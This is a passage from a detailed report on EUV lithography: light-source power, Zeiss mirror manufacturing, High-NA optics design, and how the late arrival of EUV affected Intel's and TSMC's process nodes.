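The main pulse heats the tin to about 40 times the temperature of the sun's surface. The hot tin gives off a strong band of light around 13.5 nm, but the scanner's mirrors reflect only a slice about 2 percent wide. *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas* (2026) explains that the plasma must have the right mix of charged tin atoms to emit in that slice, and that its density affects how much of the light can escape. Infrared light from the laser and ultraviolet light of longer wavelengths can also pass through the scanner and heat it or expose the resist. ASML developed a thin membrane to filter them out.

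Further improvements to the plasma may be possible. In computer simulations, *Characterization of plasmas driven by laser wavelengths in the 1.064-10.6 μm range* (2022) found that a laser with a wavelength of about 4 micrometres would turn the most energy into EUV light, while carbon dioxide lasers operate at 10.6 micrometres.

#### The collector mirror and the debris

The collector is a bowl-shaped mirror that faces the plasma and focuses its light through a small opening into the scanner. Because the mirror sits so close to the plasma, tin coats its surface and fast ions wear it away.

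Engineers protect the mirror with a flow of hydrogen, which slows the ions, carries away heat and reacts with tin on the mirror to form a gas called stannane. Pumps have to remove the stannane quickly because it can break down and put the tin back on the mirror. The hydrogen also absorbs some of the EUV light, and designers typically accept a loss of 20 to 30 percent.

At 80 watts, the collector in the NXE:3300B lost 0.6 percent of its reflectivity with every billion pulses, or five and a half hours of continuous firing, and took 120 hours to replace. Two models later, in the NXE:3400B, the collector lost 0.15 percent per billion pulses at 250 watts and took 28 hours to replace. By 2017 engineers had shown that a collector could last more than 100 billion pulses, or about 23 days of continuous firing, but the industry's original target for critical parts was 30,000 hours, or nearly three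 and a half years.

#### Keeping the dose steady

If the dose is wrong by more than a few percent, the printed features come out too wide or too narrow. The source should contribute only a fraction of a percent to that error, but its pulses vary in strength. It therefore runs below full power and keeps the rest in reserve to make up for weak pulses. In 2011 this reserve took about 45 percent of the power.

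Blocking feedback from the tin made the lasers steadier, which cut the power held in reserve from about 30 percent to 10. Better control software also helped. In a comparison on one source at about 210 watts, the old control technique gave the correct dose to only 61.6 percent of the chip areas on the wafer, while the new one met the specification.

#### Which fixes mattered most

Usable EUV power is the laser power that hits the tin, multiplied by the share converted to EUV light, the share left after the dose reserve, and the share that gets past the collector and the gas. Fomenkov and colleagues, and Fomenkov's 2017 talk, give the first three values for several light sources, and the fourth can be calculated from them.

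| Source | Laser power on the tin | Turned into EUV | Dose reserve | Share delivered (calculated) | EUV power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At customers, 2011 | 8 kW | 0.8% | 45% | 28% | 10 W |
| Laboratory, 2013 | 12 kW | 2.5% | 30% | 24% | 50 W |
| Laboratory, 2017 | 21.5 kW | 6.0% | 10% | 22% | 250 W |

EUV power rose 25-fold between 2011 and 2017. Better conversion of laser light into EUV contributed a factor of 7.5, a stronger laser 2.7, and a smaller reserve 1.6, while the share delivered fell slightly. A stronger laser alone would have left the source far short of what a factory needed. The improvements also depended on one another, because engineers needed a laser with controllable pulses before they could shape the tin well or reduce the reserve.

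### How long each advance took to reach customers

Laboratories can reach high power for a fraction of a second long before they can sustain it. In 2019, for example, Fomenkov reported 500 watts, but in 15-millisecond bursts with the laser on only 3 percent of the time. The 2008–2016 chart in the paper by Fomenkov and colleagues includes only power that stayed within the dose limits for at least an hour.

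The table below leaves out the short bursts. Its later figures come partly from ASML, whose *Our business strategy* covers 2010 to 2025. CDRInfo's *ASML Demonstrates a 250-watt EUV Source* (2017) dates the 250-watt demonstration to July 2017. The 2024 figure is from an ASML conference paper, *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput in next-generation EUV lithography* (2024), and the 2026 figure is from van Gerven's *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (2026).

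| Year | Shown in a laboratory | Running at customers or in a product |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | | 1 W |
| 2011–2012 | 30 W | 10 W |
| 2013 | 50 W | |
| 2014 | | More than 40 W, later raised to 80 W and then 100 W |
| 2015–2016 | 210 W | |
| 2017 | 250 W (July) | First 250 W sources shipped at the end of the year |
| 2018 | | 250 W |
| 2022 | 500 W | |
| 2024 | | More than 500 W, in the new NXE:3800E |
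| 2025 | 1,000 W (April) | |
| 2026 | | 600 W |
| About 2030 | | 1,000 W (planned) |

The 250-watt source first shipped about half a year after it was demonstrated. Customers waited roughly two years for the 210 watts that ASML had demonstrated, and about as long for 500 watts. The 500-watt source took more than four years if measured from the first short burst. In 2019 Fomenkov also put the usual lag at about two years. These figures are rough because a product often differs from the source in the demonstration.

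Most of EUV's delay came before these lags between demonstration and product. Engineers took about five years to raise the light source's power from 30 watts to 250 in the laboratory, then only months to start shipping the result. If they had turned every demonstration into a product immediately, chipmakers would still have had no 200-watt source before late 2015. Reaching that power sooner would have required faster research on the laser and the tin.

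### The 1,000-watt source

ASML first ran a 1,000-watt source in April 2025, but the news became widely known in February 2026 through a Reuters report, which CGTN carried as *ASML unveils EUV light source advance that could yield 50% more chips* (2026). Michael Purvis, who leads ASML's source technology, said the source produced 1,000 watts under the same requirements as at a customer, and he saw "a reasonably clear path" to 1,500 watts. According to Shilov's *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech* (2026), ASML has kept this design rather than switch to particle accelerators.

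The new source uses 100,000 droplets a second instead of 60,000, and two shaping pulses for each droplet instead of one. A 600-watt source at the old rate and a 1,000-watt source at the new one both deliver 10 millijoules of EUV light per droplet, so power rose in proportion to the droplet rate. Firing more often brings back the problem of spacing, because to stay 1.5 mm apart at the new rate, the droplets would have to travel at 150 metres a second, nearly twice as fast as in the 250-watt source.

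ASML expects a scanner with this source to expose 330 wafers an hour by 2030, up from 220 today. Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech* gives the date as 2030 or beyond. The source would then take about five years to go from demonstration to product, instead of the usual two.

Most of the remaining work appears to be in the rest of the scanner. A spokesperson told van Gerven that no obstacles to industrialising the source remained. In heise online's *EUV Lithography*, an ASML spokesperson was more cautious, calling the tests a research milestone rather than a commercial one. Both statements can be true if the first refers to the source and the second to the whole scanner, which still has to withstand the higher power permanently and move its masks faster.

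Mark van de Kerkhof of ASML explained that much of the extra light will turn into heat in the mask, the wafer and the mirrors, so the scanner will need better cooling (van de Kerkhof, 2023). EUV light also creates a thin plasma inside the scanner, which grows with power and needs tighter control, as do stray particles. *Present and Future of EUV lithography* (van de Kerkhof, 2025) adds that materials and cleaning methods need work, and that heat and unwanted wavelengths can blur the image.

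The mask's pellicle must survive 1,000 watts as well. In 2019 Fomenkov reported pellicles that had lasted 10,000 wafers at 250 watts. They let through 83 percent of the light on each pass, and the light crosses the pellicle twice, before and after it reflects off the mask, so about 31 percent was lost.

Demand may also explain some of the five years. Jayson Stewart, ASML's head of source research, said the company would be ready when customers' plans "require more EUV light to boost productivity". Chipmakers can already make their newest chips with a 500- or 600-watt source, though more slowly than with a more powerful one, whereas in 2011 a 10-watt source was too weak for volume production.

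A more powerful source could help with future nodes because smaller features need a higher dose, though it does not print finer lines by itself. If the source's power doubled, a chipmaker could double the dose and keep the exposure time the same, but it would give up the extra wafers per hour that ASML is promising.

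## How Zeiss makes EUV mirrors and what High-NA required

Zeiss makes the mirrors for EUV tools in Oberkochen, in southern Germany. These mirrors absorb most of the source's light on its way to the wafer. According to Zeiss, it delivered its first standard Low-NA optics to ASML in 2012, six years before the light source was powerful enough for volume production. For High-NA, however, ASML already had a suitable source but needed entirely new optics.

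### Why EUV optics are mirrors in a vacuum

Lenses would absorb EUV light and barely focus it. A lens bends light because light travels more slowly in glass than in air, but at 13.5 nm almost every material has a refractive index close to 1. Peter Kürz, who runs Zeiss's High-NA business, explained in World of Photonics' *Hitting a golf ball on the moon* that air absorbs EUV light too, so the light has to travel through a vacuum.

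A bare surface reflects very little EUV light that arrives head-on. Zeiss therefore coats each mirror with alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. Every boundary between the two reflects a little light, and these weak reflections add up if they leave the mirror in step. Bragg's law gives the condition:

m × wavelength = 2 × d × sin α

Here d is the thickness of one pair of layers, α is the angle between the light and the surface, and m is a whole number. For light arriving head-on, sin α is 1, so with m = 1 each pair must be about 6.75 nm thick. Es'kin and colleagues put the reflectivity of 40 to 50 pairs at about 70 percent. The coating works only up to about 11 degrees from head-on.

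In a conventional scanner, the light bounces off four mirrors in the illuminator, which shapes the beam, and six in the projection optics. The mask is also a mirror, which makes eleven reflections. Each surface reflects 70 percent of the light, so about 2 percent (0.7¹¹) reaches the wafer. Because the losses compound, raising the reflectivity of every surface from 70 to 71 percent would deliver 17 percent more light. Removing one mirror instead would deliver 43 percent more.

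### From blank to finished optics

Zeiss grinds each mirror blank to roughly the right curve. Robots then polish it, and an ion beam removes the remaining high spots by knocking atoms off the surface. After each pass, Zeiss measures the whole surface to find where it is still too high, then repeats the process.

*Optics for EUV Lithography* (Migura, 2019) lists three limits on the root-mean-square error, a kind of average over the surface, for the latest Low-NA mirrors. The limits are in picometres (pm), or thousandths of a nanometre. For comparison, a silicon atom is about 210 pm across.

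| Error in the surface | What it does to the light | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | Distorts the image | 50 pm |
| Medium-sized ripples | Scatters light within the image and lowers contrast | 80 pm |
| Fine roughness | Scatters light out of the image, so less reaches the wafer | 100 pm |

In the three earlier generations of optics, these errors ranged from 130 to 350 pm. If a 450 mm mirror were the size of Germany, a 50 pm error would be a bump a tenth of a millimetre high.

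Once the mirror has the right shape, Zeiss deposits a coating of more than 100 layers from vapour. Migura gives a tolerance of 0.2 percent for the thickness of the layers, or about 14 pm for each pair. Zeiss then checks the reflectivity with a separate instrument.

Workers glue the finished mirror into a mount, build a module around it, and test how the module moves. They fit the modules into one frame and the position sensors into another, then align the whole system. *High NA EUV optics preparing lithography for the next big step* (Gräupner, Kürz and colleagues, 2021) gives 0.1 nanoradians as the limit on unwanted tilt in a High-NA mirror. If the mirror reflected a laser beam to the moon, that tilt would move the spot by about 8 cm.

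Zeiss has not published how long each step or a full set of optics takes. Kürz said in 2020 that a single mirror of the latest generation took more than a year to make. Zeiss now says only that it machines High-NA mirrors "for months", which may not include coating and other steps.

Long production times need not limit output, because Zeiss can work on many mirrors at once. Suppose each mirror takes a year and ASML ships 65 scanners a year, each with six projection mirrors. Zeiss would then have about 390 of these mirrors in progress at any time. Adding polishing and measuring machines would increase output, but the first mirror of a new design would still take a year.

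### Why Zeiss had to invent the measuring machines

Zeiss cannot polish a mirror more accurately than it can measure it. If the measurement is wrong by 100 pm, the ion beam removes material in the wrong places and leaves an error of about that size, however many times Zeiss repeats the process.

Zeiss measures the surface with an interferometer, which combines light reflected from the mirror with a reference beam and detects tiny differences in the distances the two have travelled. Air can distort this measurement, because warming one metre of it by a thousandth of a degree changes the optical path by about a nanometre, 20 times the shape error allowed on a Low-NA mirror. Kürz said High-NA mirrors are measured in a vacuum to avoid air disturbances and acoustic vibrations.

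No existing machine could measure such large mirrors accurately enough. Zeiss and ASML therefore developed one alongside the optics, according to Zeiss's *High-NA-EUV* (2024). It is a five-by-ten-metre vacuum chamber that has more than 100,000 parts and weighs over 150 tons.

The dates suggest that this machine was one of the things holding up the mirrors. Zeiss had started making High-NA mirrors by June 2019. In September 2021 Gräupner and colleagues reported that roughness was close to its target, but a mirror they showed, still being polished, had a shape error of 0.5 nm. They were aiming to control the surface to within 30 pm, about 17 times better. In June 2022 Bihr, Gräupner and colleagues announced in *Past, Present and Future ZEISS EUV Optics* that the measurements had reached their final accuracy and that the first mirrors met their specification. The mirrors might have taken three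 years anyway, since nobody had made any of this size and shape before, but Zeiss could not have confirmed much earlier that they were finished.

### How the High-NA design works

A numerical aperture of 0.55 means a wider cone of light at the wafer, which requires bigger mirrors. The harder problem is at the mask. The optics shrink the pattern on its way to the wafer, so the cone at the mask is narrower, and its numerical aperture is smaller by the same factor. A Low-NA scanner shrinks the pattern fourfold, so its numerical aperture at the mask is 0.33 / 4 = 0.0825, or a half-angle of 4.7 degrees.

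Since the mask is a mirror, the incoming and reflected light must pass side by side. Scanners separate the two beams by tilting each one 6 degrees from perpendicular to the mask. Each beam is a cone of light, and the two overlap if the cone's half-angle is larger than that tilt. The tilt plus the half-angle is the largest angle from perpendicular at which light hits the mask, and it has to stay within the coating's range of about 11 degrees.

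| NA | Shrink | Half-angle at the mask | Steepest angle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 4 times | 4.7° | 10.7° | Works |
| 0.55 | 4 times | 7.9° | 13.9° | Beams overlap and the coating reflects poorly |
| 0.55 | 8 times | 3.9° | 9.9° | Works |

Increasing the tilt to 9 degrees would separate the beams in the second case, but some light would then arrive at about 17 degrees. The pattern on the mask stands slightly above the mirror, so it would cast longer shadows. Migura's simulations show that even at a lower NA of 0.45, a 9-degree tilt would reduce contrast too much to print 11 nm lines in one of the two directions.

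Shrinking the pattern eightfold solves this, but a standard mask would then print only 13 by 16.5 mm at a time, a quarter of the usual exposed area, or field. SPIE's *Improving the resolution of extreme-UV lithography scanners* estimates that such a scanner would expose fewer than 100 wafers an hour, even if the stages carrying the mask and wafer moved much faster.

The designers solved this with anamorphic optics, which shrink the pattern by a factor of eight in one direction and four in the other. The beams are tilted in only one plane, so only that direction needs the extra reduction. The mask carries a pattern stretched to twice its normal length in that direction, and the optics restore its proportions on the wafer.

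The resulting field measures 26 by 16.5 mm, half the usual size, so the scanner needs about twice as many exposures to cover a wafer. To recover the lost time, ASML designed the mask stage to accelerate about four times as fast as before and the wafer stage about twice as fast. It aimed to process more than 150 wafers an hour.

van Schoot, Lok and colleagues, in *The High NA EUV exposure tool*, describe how the design came about. In 2013 engineers considered a full-field version with an NA of 0.45, which was too close to 0.33 to be worthwhile, and a quarter-field version with an NA of 0.5, which was too slow. They arrived at the anamorphic design in 2014 and needed about ten more years to get from there to a first image.

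The projection optics also block the centre of the light cone, which keeps the angles on the mirrors small and lets more light through. But the formulas engineers normally use to describe optical errors assume a cone without a hole, so Zeiss and ASML had to adopt different ones.

#### Depth of focus

Depth of focus is how far the wafer's surface can be from the ideal height before the image blurs. It follows from a formula similar to the one for resolution:

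depth of focus = k2 × wavelength / NA²

The factor k2 depends on the process. If it stays the same, High-NA has (0.33 / 0.55)², or 36 percent, of the Low-NA depth of focus. With k2 = 1, the depth of focus falls from 124 nm to 45 nm. Es'kin and colleagues give a slightly larger reduction, to 34 percent, which matches a more exact formula for wide cones of light.

Better mirrors cannot restore the lost depth of focus, because it depends on the angle of the light. Chipmakers therefore need flatter wafers as well as thinner resists.

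### What the development cost and when it finished

In November 2016 ASML agreed to pay Zeiss €1 billion for 24.9 percent of Carl Zeiss SMT, the subsidiary that makes the optics (ASML, 2016). It also promised the subsidiary about €760 million over six years, with €220 million for research and development and €540 million for equipment, buildings and the supply chain. The €1 billion went to the parent company, so only the €760 million was directly committed to the optics work.

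By November 2018 Zeiss was constructing separate buildings for making, coating, measuring and assembling High-NA optics. Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited* (2019) puts Zeiss's investment in preparing for the new generation at €700 million, which may include some of ASML's money. Zeiss counts about ten million hours of High-NA research and development, or roughly 6,000 person-years.

High-NA mirrors are up to a metre across and weigh several hundred kilograms, according to Zaczek in *The Smaller the BIGGER*. They are about twice the size of Low-NA mirrors and ten times as heavy. The projection optics contain more than 40,000 parts and weigh 12 tons, and the illuminator adds another 25,000 parts and six tons.

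| Milestone | Date announced beforehand | Date achieved |
|---|---|---|
| High-NA optics | 2022 (Zeiss, in 2021) | First set on its way to ASML in April 2023 |
| First scanner for a chipmaker | "First few years" of the 2020s (ASML, in 2016) | First modules shipped to Intel in December 2023 |
| Volume production | 2025 (ASML, in 2021), then 2025–2026 (in 2024) | July 2026 |

ASML announced the production date at its 2021 investor day, which it cited again the following January. *5 things you should know about High NA EUV lithography* (Middleton, 2024) gives the date of the first shipment to Intel. The production model, the EXE:5200B, shipped in July 2025 (van Gerven, 2025, *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner*).

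High-NA therefore reached production roughly a year later than ASML forecast in 2021, though only for some layers of one Intel product. Low-NA was almost a decade late. This comparison makes High-NA look somewhat better than it should, because by 2021 Zeiss had been making its mirrors for two years and much of the uncertainty was gone. ASML's 2016 forecast was harder to get right and proved correct, although "the first few years" allowed a wide range of dates.

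Reusing existing technology probably helped, since High-NA scanners share five of their eight main parts with Low-NA scanners, including the source and the wafer stage. Suppliers still caused some of the delay. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said in 2023 that a few of them had trouble raising output and reaching the required quality, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Ship First High-NA EUV Tool This Year*. He did not name them, so they may not have included Zeiss.

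### Which work could overlap

Some of the steps must happen in order. Zeiss needs a final design before it can give a mirror its final shape, a measurement before each correction, and a correct shape before coating. It can align the real mirrors with one another only after they are coated, and ASML cannot print at High-NA resolution until it has the mirrors.

These steps took much of the time between the start of mirror production and the first chips made in volume:

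| Stage | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| From mirror production under way (June 2019) to the first mirrors within specification (June 2022) | 36 months |
| To the first optics leaving for ASML (April 2023) | 10 months |
| To the first modules leaving for Intel (December 2023) | 8 months |
| To volume production (July 2026) | 31 months |

The first two dates are the dates of Zeiss presentations, so the events they reported may have happened somewhat earlier. Even so, mirrors and optics account for nearly four of the seven years.

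Meanwhile, Zeiss practised assembling mirror modules using aluminium dummies in place of the mirrors, and ASML installed an early set of projection optics in a scanner to test the new mechanics, motors and electronics. The companies also divided the scanner into four modules that they could build and test separately: the wafer module in Veldhoven, the mask module in Wilton, the optics in Oberkochen and the source in San Diego.

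Some process work also started before the scanner was ready, so chipmakers did not have to start from nothing when their machines arrived. Researchers chose resists using a small 0.5-NA exposure tool in Berkeley, and imec practised joining two half-fields on a Low-NA scanner. In June 2024 ASML and imec opened a shared laboratory in Veldhoven, where chipmakers could develop processes on a prototype scanner while waiting for their own. ASML (2024) said this could "significantly accelerate the learning curve".

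Spending on measuring machines and buildings before any mirrors were finished made this overlap possible. Spending also increases the number of optics Zeiss can make, but slowly. Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* reports that Zeiss is adding about 25,000 square metres at Oberkochen and opened the first building in July 2026, four years after breaking ground. ASML had €1.91 billion in outstanding loans to Zeiss SMT at the end of 2025. ASML is also cutting scanner build time from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16, but this does not speed up mirror polishing.

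### Plans for optics beyond 0.55 NA

ASML uses the name Hyper-NA for optics with a numerical aperture of about 0.75 or more. With k1 at 0.32, an NA of 0.75 would print a half-pitch of 5.8 nm, compared with 8 nm for High-NA. Depth of focus would fall again, to about 54 percent of the High-NA value and 19 percent of the Low-NA value. Even if the optics shrank the mask pattern eightfold, light would strike the mask at up to 11.4 degrees, slightly outside the range of today's coatings. The mask might therefore need a different coating, or the optics might need to shrink the pattern more.

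Hyper-NA optics may not have to be much larger. *ASML teases detail of hyper-NA EUV optics* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that ASML can keep them compact by moving the last mirror closer to the wafer, though this increases unwanted reflection. Es'kin and colleagues expect an NA of 0.75 to require more mirrors, and two extra mirrors that each reflect 70 percent of the light would cut it by about half. An imec researcher quoted on SemiWiki also expects Hyper-NA to need polarisers, which block some of the light and add to the cost. To recover some light, ASML and Zeiss are studying an illuminator with one fewer mirror.

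ASML has not committed to building Hyper-NA scanners. Fouquet told investors in 2024 that the company would go ahead when customers needed them and the business case made sense. Storms (2025) describes a common platform for Low-NA and High-NA scanners that could also take Hyper-NA optics, so ASML would have less of the machine to develop from scratch.

Malik's *The Future Of EUV* reports that Benschop told a 2026 conference the industry would probably need the next step by the second half of the 2030s. High-NA took almost ten years to go from ASML's 2016 investment to volume production. At the same pace, Hyper-NA would need a similar investment before 2030 to be in production by the end of the 2030s.

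## What happened to nodes while EUV was late

In 2003, Intel planned to use EUV for pilot production at the 45 nm node in 2007 or 2008, if scanners were available, and for full production at 32 nm in 2009 (Halfhill, 2003, *Intel Gets Extreme in 2009*). EUV scanners were not productive enough for full production until 2018, but the 32 nm node still came out in 2009, made with immersion scanners.

### How the forecasts slipped

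Some forecasts had been even more optimistic. According to SEMI's *Lithography trends patterning not like it used to be*, the industry first scheduled EUV for 65 nm, a node that Intel reached in 2005. Wally Rhines, then head of the design-software company Mentor Graphics, collected later forecasts for a conference talk that SemiWiki reported. In 2003 the industry expected EUV in 2009. By 2005 it expected 2011, and by 2006 it expected 2013, so the expected date had slipped by four years in only three years. The next forecast, 2015, was also too early. Paul McLellan, who wrote up the talk, wrongly predicted that EUV would never work economically.

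Rhines's list also included a scanner using 157 nm light, which was meant to come between 193 nm and EUV. The industry expected it in 2007, then in 2009, and then dropped it. Chipmakers therefore had to manage without either a 157 nm or an EUV scanner while EUV was late.

Chipmakers had some warning that EUV would be late. As early as 2003, IBM would not commit to a date for it, because it was unsure about the scanners, the supply of defect-free masks and how long older lithography would last. Semiconductor Digest's *ITRS 2010* (2011) reported that by 2010 the industry's shared roadmap contained backup plans for lithography. In 2010 Yan Borodovsky, a senior Intel lithographer, said immersion would still be a viable option for Intel's production in 2015, according to Nikon Precision's *Intel Sr. Fellow Recommends Complementary Solutions for ArF Extension*. Merritt's *Intel sees quad-patterned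 path to 10 nm chips* (2012) reported that Bohr had found a way to make even 10 nm chips with immersion. It would need four-fold patterning on some layers, but Bohr called it "still economical". An expected delay does less damage than a surprise because engineers can design the node around it.

### The nodes that arrived without EUV

The table below gives the year each company began volume production of each node. Intel's dates up to 10 nm come from Shilov's *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* (2018), and TSMC's come mainly from its own announcements and SemiWiki's *TSMC Logic Technology Wiki*. Samsung's column starts at 14 nm, where it caught up with TSMC.

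| Node | Intel | TSMC | Samsung | Scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 or 40 nm | 2007 | 2008 | | 193 nm without water at Intel, immersion at TSMC |
| 32 or 28 nm | 2009 | 2011 | | Immersion, with double patterning at Intel |
| 22 or 20 nm | 2011 | 2014 | | Immersion with double patterning |
| 16 or 14 nm | 2014 | 2015 | 2015 | Immersion with double patterning, and some triple at Intel |
| 10 nm | 2019 | 2017 | 2016 | Immersion with multi-patterning |
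| 7 nm | 2023, renamed Intel 4 | 2018 (N7), 2019 (N7+) | 2018–2019 | Immersion for N7, EUV for some layers of the others |
| 5 nm | | 2020 | 2020 | EUV for the finest layers |

The rows group nodes by name, so Intel's 10 nm sits a row above the 7 nm nodes that it roughly matches in density.

EUV's absence did not delay Intel's nodes from 65 nm to 22 nm. In 2003, Intel scheduled 65 nm for 2005, 45 nm for 2007 and 32 nm for 2009. It met all three dates, although it had expected to need EUV for 32 nm. Intel did not use immersion lithography at 45 nm. TechInsights' *Technology Roadmap Intel Processors 2014* (2014) shows the company switching to immersion and double patterning at 32 nm. The 22 nm node followed on schedule in 2011.

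TSMC kept up a similar pace for longer. Between 2008 and 2018 it introduced five new nodes (28, 20, 16, 10 and 7 nm), or one every two years, all without EUV. The 2010 roadmap update that added the backup plans for lithography even moved the half-pitch targets for memory chips a year earlier.

Intel slowed down after 2011, taking three years to reach 14 nm and another five to reach volume production at 10 nm. TSMC also had no EUV in those years but did not slow down, so the lack of EUV cannot fully explain Intel's slowdown. Intel was either attempting something harder or doing the work less well.

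### What multi-patterning cost

The fins of Intel's 10 nm transistors are thin ridges of silicon that carry the current. Intel made them with quadruple patterning, which halves the spacing, or pitch, of the printed lines twice. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* describes how this reduced the pitch from 136 nm to 34 nm.

This method produces only long parallel lines. The factory then has to cut them into separate wires, and the cuts may need several masks of their own. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* quotes an estimate that quadruple patterning with three cuts can take 60 operations, including depositions, etches, cleans and exposures. Borodovsky calculated that even a simple layout would need five masks and five exposures with immersion alone. EUV can print many such layers directly, each with one mask, one exposure and one round of coating, developing and etching.

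The extra masks added up across the chip. Semiconductor Engineering compiled these estimates before 7 nm production began, allowing roughly a day in the factory for each mask layer:

| Node | Mask layers | Days in the factory |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 40–50 | About 40 |
| 14 and 10 nm | 60 | 60 |
| 7 nm without EUV | 80–85 | 80–85 |
| 5 nm without EUV | 100 | 100 |

Michael Lercel of ASML said that EUV could take at least a month off the time needed to process a 7 nm wafer. ASML sells EUV scanners and so had an interest in the claim, but it is plausible because most of the saving comes from work outside the scanner. An immersion scanner running at 275 wafers an hour needs 39 seconds to expose one wafer three times. An early production EUV scanner, at 125 wafers an hour, needs 29 seconds to expose it once. EUV saves only ten seconds of exposure, but the factory also avoids two rounds of etching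 and cleaning, and the queues for each machine.

Longer production times can delay a node as well as raise its cost. Engineers improve yield by changing the process, running wafers through it and examining the results. If they need twelve full rounds, one after another, and each takes a month longer, the node arrives a year later. Real factories lose less time than this because they run several experiments at once and test many changes on part of the process. Gary Patton, then chief technology officer of the contract chipmaker GlobalFoundries, said in *The Future of Silicon* (Cutress, 2018) that quadruple patterning lengthened the process and slowed the rise in yield, but had "not been one of the major issues" at his company's 7 nm node.

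Extra passes also create more chances for defects. Suppose a chip has ten critical layers and each pass ruins 1 percent of the chips. About 90 percent survive with one pass per layer, but only 61 percent survive with five. To get back to 90 percent, engineers would have to cut the loss per pass to about 0.2 percent. Multi-patterning can therefore reach the same yield as a single exposure, but only after more process learning.

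### Why Intel's 10 nm node was late

Intel's 10 nm node is the one most likely to have been delayed by a late scanner. In July 2015 the company moved the date from 2016 to 2017 (Burt, 2015, *Intel Confirms Delay in 10nm Processors to 2017*). Krzanich blamed at least part of the delay on the difficulty of printing finer features, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Intel Hits Snag On The Way To Next-Generation Chips*. By January 2018 Intel was shipping small numbers of 10 nm chips, which Shilov identified as dual-core laptop processors, some without graphics. In April it postponed volume production to 2019.

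In Intel's *Earnings Call Transcript 2018* (2018), Krzanich gave investors two reasons for the yield problems. He said they were "really tied to this being the last technology tied to not having EUV", with some features needing four, five or six layers of patterning. He also admitted that Intel had been too ambitious in aiming for 2.7 times the density of the previous node, compared with 2.4 times at 14 nm and, by his estimate, 1.5 to 2 times at other companies.

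James (2017) explains in *Intel Unveils More 10nm Details* how Intel planned to reach that density. Intel set the pitch of its finest wires at 36 nm, just below double patterning's limit of about 40 nm, so it needed quadruple patterning for the wires as well as the fins. James called this "really ambitious". Intel also moved each gate's electrical contact from beside the working part of the transistor to directly above it, and used fewer inactive gates between neighbouring circuits. Intel said these two changes increased density by about 30 percent. Without them, the node would have been roughly 2.1 times as dense as 14 nm (2.7 divided by 1.3), close to what its competitors were attempting.

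At the same node, Intel began using cobalt in the chip's wiring. TOP500's *In Intel's Arduous Journey to 10 nm, Moore's Law Comes Up Short* lists quadruple patterning and new materials for contacts and metal layers among the likely causes of the poor yield, but notes that outsiders could only speculate. In July 2018, after Krzanich had resigned, Intel's chief engineering officer, Murthy Renduchintala, gave a broader explanation in the *INTC Q2 2018 Earnings Call*. He said the challenge was delivering "all the revolutionary modules" that the density target required. A module is a group of process steps, so his explanation covers the patterning, the new contacts and the new materials.

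Intel has not published a breakdown of its yield losses, so outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed. Krzanich's account points to patterning. He said the transistors worked and performed as intended, and the remaining problem was defects and cost. But he was speaking to investors, and an industry-wide shortage of EUV scanners was a more comfortable explanation than a mistake by Intel.

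Comparison with other chipmakers suggests that the combination of immersion lithography and an aggressive target caused Intel's delays. Siliconics lists a wire pitch of 40 nm for GlobalFoundries' 7 nm process, and TSMC chose the same pitch for its own. Both could make their wires with double patterning. Intel's wires were only 10 percent closer together, but that required another round of patterning. TSMC's 7 nm process entered volume production in April 2018, the same month that Intel announced its second long postponement. A node of about the same density was therefore possible on the scanners Intel already had.

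Intel's next node gives another reason to doubt that EUV would have solved the problem. Intel planned to use EUV at 7 nm and lowered its density target to 2.4 times, and Krzanich told investors he did not expect the same trouble. In July 2020 Intel delayed that node too (Fortune, 2020). It reached customers in December 2023 under the name Intel 4, more than four years after TSMC and Samsung began selling chips made with EUV. Intel may have struggled partly because it adopted EUV late and had less practice with it, but the scanners were ready by then.

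If EUV scanners had been ready a year sooner, in 2017, they would still have missed Intel's original 2016 launch. Intel had settled on an immersion process years before, and it would have needed time to learn the new machine and redesign some layers. EUV could have replaced some of the most troublesome steps without a full redesign. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017* reports that GlobalFoundries, for example, planned to use EUV first for contacts and for vias, the vertical links between layers of wiring, and expected to need 25 percent fewer masks for its critical layers. A similar change might have given Intel a little help before 2019. But to prevent the delay, EUV would have needed to be dependable by about 2013, when the light sources in customers' machines delivered only tens of watts.

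Intel's 10 nm node would probably have arrived sooner if EUV scanners had been ready five years earlier, but probably not if they had been ready only one year earlier. A less ambitious design would also have brought the node forward, using the existing scanners. Intel's choice of target is therefore the more useful explanation for the delay, although the target was hard to reach only because EUV was missing.

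Intel could also wait because its 14 nm chips were still improving. Krzanich said that improvements of more than 70 percent in their performance had given the company "breathing room" to fix its yields. TOP500 argues that releasing 10 nm products made little economic sense until they offered more transistors per dollar than the high-yielding 14 nm ones. If the 14 nm node had been weaker, Intel might have accepted a poor yield and begun selling 10 nm chips in volume sooner.

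### Three approaches to 7 nm

At 7 nm, chipmakers could choose for the first time whether to use EUV, and they chose differently.

TSMC started volume production of its 7 nm node, N7, without EUV. Shilov (2018) reported in *TSMC Kicks Off Volume Production of 7nm Chips* that N7 had more than a dozen customers when production began. By August 2020, TSMC had made over a billion good chips on its 7 nm technology. It introduced EUV with N7+, which entered volume production in the second quarter of 2019. TSMC (2019) reported that N7+ was 15 to 20 percent denser than N7 and already had similar yields.

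An earlier EUV scanner would not have changed the date of N7, because TSMC made N7 without EUV. It could have brought N7+ forward by as much as a year, perhaps early enough to replace N7 as the first version. TSMC's customers would then have had somewhat denser chips in 2018, but not 7 nm chips any sooner. Releasing N7 first also let TSMC learn to use EUV on a few layers while it supplied customers with N7 chips, so a problem with the new scanner would have delayed only N7+.

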